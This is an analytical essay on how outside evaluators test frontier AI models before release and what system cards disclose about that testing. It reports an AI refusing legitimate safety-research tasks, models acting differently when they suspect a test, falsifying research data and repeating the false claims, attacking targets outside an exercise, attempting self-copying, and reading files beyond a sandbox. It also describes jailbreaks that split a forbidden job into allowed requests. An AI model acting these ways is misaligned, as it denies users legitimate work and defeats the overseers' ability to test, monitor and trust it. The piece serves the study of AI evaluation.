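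The LessWrong critique objects that Anthropic buried Apollo's decision as "a procedural footnote" when it should have been an alarm. This is only partly fair, because Anthropic could have left Apollo out of the card but disclosed both the decision and the reason for it. Apollo's lack of a verdict is easy to overlook, though, in Anthropic's later report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Anthropic wrote there that its alignment assessment, which drew partly on external testing, "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals", as quoted in METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026). The mention of external testing is accurate, since UK AISI had also tested the model, but readers couldn't tell from that sentence that Apollo, an outside specialist in hidden goals, had tried to test the model and given no verdict.

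Later in 2026, refusals hampered SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, and cheating hampered METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. Time was still a problem in September, when Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra.

### Why suspicious models take longer to test

After its experiment on o3, Apollo Research advised evaluators in May 2026 to assume that models are always aware they are being tested and that this awareness materially affects every black-box result.

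Evaluators can respond by writing scenarios that the model mistakes for real work, but this is slow. The tester first has to run a scenario and read the model's reasoning to find out which details, sometimes small ones, made it suspect a test. Anthropic reports that during training, Opus 4.6 wondered whether it was being tested when it had to use an empty database and when it had to prove a false theorem. A convincing scenario therefore needs solvable problems and a working database with plausible contents.

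The tester then fixes the scenario, runs it again and checks that the model is less suspicious. The scenario must still give the model an opportunity to misbehave. Removing one clue may only reveal the next, so this can take several rounds.

AI can speed up the work, but it sometimes refuses to help. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to build a tool that would disguise test prompts by removing signs of a test, inventing a user history and varying the wording. Anthropic wanted the tool to improve safety evaluations, but the model refused on the grounds that the tool would undermine them. Opus 4.6 refused about 14% of a set of reasonable safety-research tasks, down from around 60% for the Claude 4.5 models. Anthropic says rewording the request often gets past these refusals.

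With only a week, a tester has to choose between running old scenarios, which the model may recognise, and building new ones, which the tester may not have time to run. Apollo Research notes that Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 to suppress its awareness of tests. An outside evaluator with deep enough access to do the same could get more from its existing scenarios, even in a short time.

### What a clean result can prove

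Simple arithmetic can help show which tests a short window limits most. Suppose a tester runs one scenario 1,000 times and the model never misbehaves. If the model's true rate of misbehaviour were 0.3%, each run would have a 99.7% chance of being clean, and the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be roughly 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

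For any large number of independent runs, n, without a single case of misbehaviour, the rate in that scenario is probably below about 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

A tester with few runs can easily miss rare behaviour. OpenAI reported that in one of Apollo's evaluations, GPT-4.5 tried to copy itself out of its environment in 2% of cases. A tester who ran that evaluation 30 times would have had a 55% chance of never seeing this. The tester would have needed about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

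Anthropic ran a much larger test on Opus 4.6, giving it 9,000 randomly chosen requests that staff had made to the company's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic reported that its checks flagged no sabotage. The sabotage rate for such requests is therefore probably below 0.033%, or one in 3,000, if the checks would have caught every case. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about one in 1,500. Even one in 3,000 could matter, because a million such requests a day would produce more than 300 cases.

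#### More runs or more scenarios

Repeated runs of one scenario don't show how the model behaves in other situations. Similarly, OpenAI warned in the GPT-4.5 card that its confidence intervals can be too narrow when a test has few problems, especially if the model almost always passes or almost always fails. OpenAI calculates the intervals from the variation between attempts at the same problem, which leaves out much of the variation between problems.

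Suppose a tester writes ten scenarios, runs each one 100 times and sees no misbehaviour. It has 1,000 clean runs, so the average rate across those ten scenarios is probably below 0.3%. But the tester has sampled only ten situations. Even if it had picked them at random from everything the model will encounter, as many as 26% of situations could still provoke the behaviour. (The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives 26%. The 3/n rule is less accurate for such a small number and gives 30%.)

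If the tester ran each scenario 1,000 times, the limit on the average rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.03%, but the 26% wouldn't change. Reducing the 26% to 3% would take about 100 scenarios. In practice, evaluators look for situations likely to cause trouble, so ten good scenarios may be worth more than ten random ones, but they still cover only what somebody thought of and had time to build.

The result is weaker still if the model suspects it is being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 voiced this suspicion in 52% of samples. If a model always behaves well when it is suspicious, 480 of 1,000 clean runs would be informative, and the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour would rise only from 0.3% to about 0.6%. But if the model recognises the test every time, whether or not it says so, even a million clean runs would be no evidence about its behaviour in real use.

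Evaluators who only want to repeat existing tests have a weak case for more time, because a week is long enough for thousands of automated runs if the developer allows enough usage. The case is much stronger when evaluators need new scenarios, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6.

### The case against a longer wait

Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. Competition explains the short testing windows but does not justify them. OpenAI defended them by citing automation, which is reasonable for measuring performance on an established set of tasks but less convincing for finding out how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

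Evaluators have also said their access improved. METR called its GPT-5 evaluation "a big step forward", though it expected that keeping up with more capable models would take considerable work. It called the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation "an excellent step forward". OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what the company gives outside testers: early checkpoints, selected internal results, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, direct access to the chain of thought. Where necessary, OpenAI also agrees not to retain their data. These measures address some of the weaknesses OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4.5 card, particularly the risk of sandbagging, and they don't require delaying a launch.

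A more fundamental objection is that evaluation shouldn't concentrate on the weeks before launch. METR wrote in its o3 report that capability testing before deployment "is not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself", in a passage quoted by TechCrunch. Apollo Research also considers tests of the final checkpoint insufficient, partly because severe risks can arise earlier, from a company's own use of the model. According to Apollo, such tests couldn't have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as one involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

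#### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's preferred solution is "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work alongside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this in September 2026. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo welcomes the promises but warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence the company's decisions.

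On 16 November, OpenAI signed first-phase agreements with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and the planned investigations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

Embedded evaluators could also spend months writing scenarios with early checkpoints, which would make it much easier to justify giving them only a short time with the final version.

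Testing after release is a weaker substitute for testing before it, because people are already using the model, and the developer can't take it back if it has let anyone download the weights. Extra time doesn't necessarily help either. When METR reviewed Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4.6 in March, a month after the launch, it ran into the same problem that had stopped Apollo.

### Whether evaluators keep quiet to be invited back

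An evaluator that complains about a developer risks losing access to the next model. In September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, NPR reported that there were many questions about the field's independence (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

The best evidence that evaluators hold back is METR's admission that it did so in its pilot Frontier Risk Report, though only on claims it considered minor and hard to defend.

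Other signs are ambiguous. City AM quotes an anonymous current tester of OpenAI's models, who may have feared losing work or may just have been bound by a confidentiality agreement. The commercial testers Irregular and Gray Swan made none of the complaints in the table above. They may be protecting their relationships with clients, or they may have had enough time.

There is little public evidence that developers punish evaluators for complaining. METR criticised the short time it had with o3 in April 2025, and OpenAI gave it better access to GPT-5 three months later. After Apollo Research declined to assess Opus 4.6, OpenAI used Apollo to test GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and then signed it up as an embedded evaluator. Apollo wrote in May 2026 that it had been working with all the frontier labs on pre-release testing.

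METR's list of evaluation reports has a gap for Anthropic between Claude 3.7 in April 2025 and Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic shared confidential material with METR for several reviews during that period, so the gap is poor evidence of retaliation.

METR, Apollo and UK AISI are among the best-known evaluators, so a developer that dropped one of them would attract attention. A small firm with one large client can't count on the same attention if it is dropped, and its contract may prevent it from saying that it ran out of time. Developers could reduce this problem by asking every tester to write one sentence for the system card on whether it had enough time and access, and printing that sentence unedited.

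## Two system cards of September 2026 read line by line

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them, these are one model with two sets of safeguards, and only vetted users get the less restricted Mythos version. Two days later, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Both companies name several outside testers and report some unwelcome findings, but neither answers all five questions for any tester.

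### The answers in one table

"Not stated" means the developer doesn't give the answer where it describes that tester's work. The Claude rows cover testers of weapons risk, automated AI research and cyber safeguards. Anthropic describes outside red teaming for prompt injection in a separate section.

| Model | Tester and subject | Time | Version | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
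| Astra | Apollo Research: deception and sabotage | Three days | Near-final, "representative" | Visible chain of thought for two of the days | Not stated |
| Astra | UK AISI: alignment, and how easily monitors can follow the model | "Limited"; dates not stated | Not stated | Raw chain of thought | Designed a new test; right to publish not stated |
| Astra | SecureBio: biology | Not stated | Pre-release, helpful-only and two safeguarded versions | Filters off for capability tests; chain of thought not stated | Not stated |
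| Astra | Irregular: cyberattacks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Astra | Gray Swan: prompt injection | Not stated | Checkpoint with safeguards on | Not stated | Worked "in collaboration" with OpenAI |
| Astra | Four unnamed private organisations: jailbreaks | Not stated | Safeguards on; checkpoint not stated | Feedback on which safeguard blocked a request | OpenAI judged severity; payment not stated |
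| Claude | METR: automation of AI research | 10 business days | Unclear | Visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | METR's own text; payment and right to publish not stated |
| Claude | Trajectory Labs: cyber safeguards | About 74 hours | Fable 5.1 | Not stated | Under contract |
| Claude | 10a Labs: cyber safeguards | Not stated; over 6,700 prompts | Fable 5.1 | Not stated | Under contract |
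| Claude | Gray Swan: cyber safeguards | Not stated | Fable 5.1 | Not stated | Wrote its own tasks; payment not stated |
| Claude | Frontier Design Group: biology exercise | 16 hours for participants | Generally an earlier helpful-only version | Web search and research tools | Not stated |
| Claude | Unnamed outside experts: biological and chemical weapons | Not stated | Generally an earlier helpful-only version | Web search and research tools | Not stated |

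Both system cards name Gray Swan, but it tested different things. It measured how often hidden instructions could hijack Astra, and it tried to get Claude Fable 5.1 to help with cyberattacks. The fact that Gray Swan tested both models is therefore no basis for comparing them. Both cards also name SecureBio, but it tested only Astra. For Fable 5.1, it helped write tests that Anthropic ran.

### The testers of GPT-6 Astra

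OpenAI's launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), mentions "internal and external jailbreak testing" but doesn't name any of the testers. The opening section of the full card is nearly identical and doesn't name them either. Their names appear across later sections on robustness, alignment, monitoring, biology and cybersecurity.

Apollo Research gets the most complete description. It ran six test environments and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Its testing lasted three days, compared with the EU Code's 20 business days. Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR had been able to read it in June. This lack of access later limited what Apollo could say about Astra.

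#### UK AISI's two assignments

UK AISI placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra went after targets outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing identities to deceive developers and making useful contributions to a software project so that its developers would later accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra went after outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

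In a related test of its own, OpenAI planted two tempting but forbidden services inside very hard hacking exercises, and Astra never attacked them. OpenAI warned that this was limited evidence about other situations. UK AISI tested a different situation and found the behaviour, which is a good reason to let outsiders design their own tests.

UK AISI cautioned that Astra often considered whether the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated, the result is much weaker evidence about how it would behave in real use. UK AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

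In the launch summary, OpenAI says that Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at "staying within its authorized scope" and doesn't mention UK AISI's finding. The card omits the institute's finding that Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI's claim may be right for the situations it tested, but a reader of the summary wouldn't know that a government tester had found a case that suggests otherwise.

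UK AISI also studied whether people or software monitoring Astra could rely on its written reasoning. It couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It noticed that the reasoning summaries from the ordinary API were sometimes missing, in up to 80% of cases on long simulated cyber tasks. It plans to use those summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations, so the fault matters for the safety of future tests as well as for customers.

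#### SecureBio and Irregular

OpenAI describes the model versions SecureBio tested well. SecureBio had a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only version and two safeguarded configurations, and OpenAI identifies the checkpoint behind most of the scores. Readers can also check one of OpenAI's own results against SecureBio's. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI scored Astra at 55.8% if refusals count as wrong and 63.1% if they count as right. SecureBio excluded refusals and got 57.8%, which is between the two, as expected if both teams measured the same ability.

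Irregular's entry contains many results but almost no information about the test conditions. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

That seems to conflict with OpenAI's own expert-led tests, in which Astra used previously unknown flaws to break into a hardened browser and an operating system. The browser attack took 29 hours against a build that turned out to lack some protections, then another 12 hours to adapt to the official release. OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of the job.

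Irregular's result may have been lower because it used different targets, a weaker checkpoint, a smaller computing budget or less time. OpenAI could have narrowed down the explanation with a sentence such as "Irregular tested the launch checkpoint for eight days, with no more than ten hours per challenge" (the figures are invented). The omission does little harm here because OpenAI adopted the more worrying conclusion. It would be serious if a company used an external evaluator's lower result to justify weaker safeguards.

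#### The four unnamed organisations

Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra, and OpenAI reports that they found nothing that met its severity criteria. OpenAI first checks whether an attack produces help that its policies should block. If it does, OpenAI measures how much the attack damages the model's performance, since a confused model is of little use to an attacker. These criteria are sensible, but the reported result could mean either that the four found nothing at all or that they found several attacks OpenAI considered minor.

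OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it put mitigations in place. Its internal attackers could read the model's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies. The outside testers had only a testing API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. They may have missed what OpenAI found because they saw less, or they may have tested after OpenAI had fixed it. It is hard to give their clean result much weight without knowing who they were, when they tested or for how many hours.

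#### METR and CAISI

The text of the Astra card mentions neither METR nor CAISI, though both had worked on recent OpenAI models, CAISI on GPT-5.5 and METR on GPT-5.6 Sol. The omission does not show that neither saw Astra. CAISI's tests can go unreported, and METR may have been busy, declined, or done work that wasn't ready.

The absence shows only that OpenAI didn't publicly cite any finding by METR or CAISI in support of this launch. OpenAI rates the model as Critical in cybersecurity, so readers would reasonably want to know whether the American government's testers had examined it. OpenAI could have told them without revealing anything secret, by writing either "CAISI tested the model before launch, and we can't publish its results" or "CAISI did not test this model before launch."

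### A sound and an unsound inference about Astra

A reader can safely conclude that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. UK AISI reported 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the tests may differ in difficulty and length. But both teams found a large difference in the same direction, and OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate it, since greater control over reasoning makes a model harder to monitor.

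UK AISI said it had not directly tested whether Astra evades monitors, and it made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. A model's ability to control its reasoning is a reason for concern about hidden plans, but it does not prove that the model has any.

Apollo's numbers invite a much less reliable conclusion: that an outside tester showed Astra to be far more honest than Sol. The reasoning would go like this:

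1. In a simulated research task, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, a rate about 200 times lower.
2. Chance can't explain so large a difference, even though Sol had only 100 runs.
3. Astra must therefore be more honest.

The third step doesn't follow, because Astra may have behaved better after recognising the test. Apollo found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting and in 50.6% at "max". GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at "xhigh". Apollo couldn't compare Astra with Sol, which is the comparison that matters here, because it didn't have Sol's chain of thought.

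Apollo itself said that, with so much awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. OpenAI deserves credit for printing this caveat, which a chart of the two percentages alone would omit.

Apollo could have helped readers a good deal by adding a sentence on how often Astra falsified data in runs where it showed no sign of suspicion. In its own simulation of staff coding tasks, OpenAI excluded the cases where either model voiced awareness of being tested and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol. A similar figure from Apollo would have shown whether the low rate depended on runs where Astra openly suspected a test, though it wouldn't have ruled out unspoken awareness.

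Even without that figure, the 17 falsifications show that Astra will sometimes falsify research data in this setting. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. About 34 would have been expected at the original rate, so the explanation almost certainly made a difference.

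### The testers of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

The general section on external testing, near the start of Anthropic's card, is the least informative place to look. Anthropic says that it ran most evaluations itself and that outsiders tested "different iterations of the model": versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. It says their input contributes to its decisions, as it also said in the Mythos 5 card in June. It thanks the testers but doesn't name them.

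That section also leaves out UK AISI, which reportedly had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and none of the card's headings refers to a government tester. If the card had included the sentence "We did not give UK AISI access to this model before release," readers would not have had to learn this from the press.

#### Ten days with METR

Anthropic printed METR's findings in METR's own words over about two pages. They include details that a company summary would probably have left out.

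METR based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff who tracks AI research. It also drew on background knowledge from its own earlier work. Its tests were a supplement. Over 10 business days, half the EU Code's figure, METR used the model through an API with visible reasoning and ran three tasks:

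- Sunlight, in which the model does open-ended research and writes a report.
- A low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.
- A set of conceptual arguments that test the model's reasoning.

Mythos 5.1 did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 in the training contest, though METR thought that Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 did worse than experts on the other two tasks, which need more judgement.

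METR also used a source that it was "not able to disclose at this time" and that made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers can't weigh that source or tell whether it came from Anthropic. Mentioning it is still useful, because METR's conclusion would otherwise seem to depend only on the evidence listed.

It is surprisingly difficult to work out which version METR had. Anthropic makes three statements about versions:

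1. Unless it says otherwise, results in the card come from the final snapshots.
2. All the evaluations in the section that contains METR's work used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1.
3. Two pages after that statement, in the same section, biological and chemical testing used several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only one.

The third statement contradicts the second, so the second can't establish what METR tested. The dates can't either. METR had ten business days of access before the launch on Tuesday 1 September, so its access began on 18 August at the latest, and probably earlier, since METR needed time to write. Anthropic may have had the final snapshot by then. The statement "METR used the final snapshot throughout" would have removed the doubt.

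#### The safeguard testers

Anthropic gives unusually concrete measures of effort for two of the companies that attacked Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got no working exploit in 24 scenarios and got useful answers to only 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

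A tester's finding can change before it appears in a system card, as Trajectory Labs' did. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work to find and fix a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had divided a forbidden job into requests that were each allowed. Six of those ten produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a weaker second model that supplied the crucial steps.

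Anthropic provides enough detail for a reader to follow its reasoning, and most of it is persuasive. The weak point is its closing remark that it expects less capable models to "produce comparable results when unaided". Whether Fable 5.1 gave the attackers any real help depends on that prediction. If the weaker model couldn't have written the four exploits alone, the safeguards let through pieces that mattered. Trajectory Labs or Anthropic could have tested this by giving the weaker model the same four tasks without Fable 5.1's material, and reported the result in one sentence. Anthropic also doesn't say whether Trajectory Labs agreed with its reading of the transcripts.

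#### The biology testers and "a partner"

For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic used panels of internal and external experts but did not name the external ones. Two chemistry experts judged the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third rated it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. With so few people, one expert's skill at using the model could account for much of the difference, so including the experts' experience with AI tools would have helped.

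Frontier Design Group ran a more structured exercise in which five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. Participants generally used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic warns that some weaknesses in scientific judgement may be more pronounced in that version than in the finished model. Anthropic cites those weaknesses as its reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below its higher danger level for biological weapons, and acknowledges that the difference between versions modestly reduces its confidence.

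Anthropic also says in its executive summary that an outside tester, described as "a partner", saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the sealed test environment) and read files outside it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. The summary doesn't identify the partner or say whether it agreed with the rating, and the card's section on the incident comes about 90 pages later. Having seen the incident, the partner was well placed to judge its severity, so the summary should have included its opinion alongside Anthropic's.

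### A sound and an unsound inference about Mythos 5.1

METR says almost directly that Mythos 5.1 "likely" couldn't take over AI research projects lasting several weeks. It argues that such projects depend on judgement and foresight, and that the model performed below expert level on the two tasks that tested these most. METR ran few tests, but the Anthropic researcher it interviewed had formed a similar impression.

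METR did not verify Anthropic's finding that the model is below its danger threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would consider that threshold crossed if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI were dramatically speeding up progress. METR states in a footnote that it did not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also considered Anthropic's method for calculating the speed-up outside the scope of its work. METR's findings make it less likely that the model meets the first condition, but they provide little independent evidence about the second.

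Anthropic writes in its executive summary that the model's effect on the pace of AI research is "in line with current trends" and that METR's findings were consistent with the company's assessment. METR reached a compatible overall conclusion, but it also found that the result in the training contest was "consistent with an above-trend increase" in some abilities relevant to AI research. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was describing the company's overall progress and METR was describing particular skills. But a reader who saw only the summary would miss the one METR result that pointed towards faster progress.

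Anthropic could have prevented both misunderstandings by adding this sentence to its summary: "METR did not assess our threshold, and it saw above-trend gains in some research skills."

### Compared with earlier cards

OpenAI's reporting of testing times has hardly changed in more than a year. It named five outside testers of Astra but gave a clear duration for only one, Apollo. The cards for o3 and GPT-5.5 also gave a clear duration for only one tester. OpenAI published SecureBio's dates in April but left them out of the September card for Astra. Because OpenAI has now disclosed the duration for a different tester in each of three cards, confidentiality is unlikely to be a general obstacle.

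OpenAI also extended the Astra card after publication, and the additions contain less about external evaluators. On 22 September it added an appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which describes no external tests of either. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI to withhold its models from UK AISI for the launch of Sol and Luna. A week later, OpenAI added an appendix on dots, its always-on personal agents. It says that "internal and external teams" tried to trick the agents into leaking data, but doesn't name the external teams. The work by Apollo, UK AISI, SecureBio, Irregular and Gray Swan described in the card was on GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't evidence that outsiders tested GPT-6 Sol.
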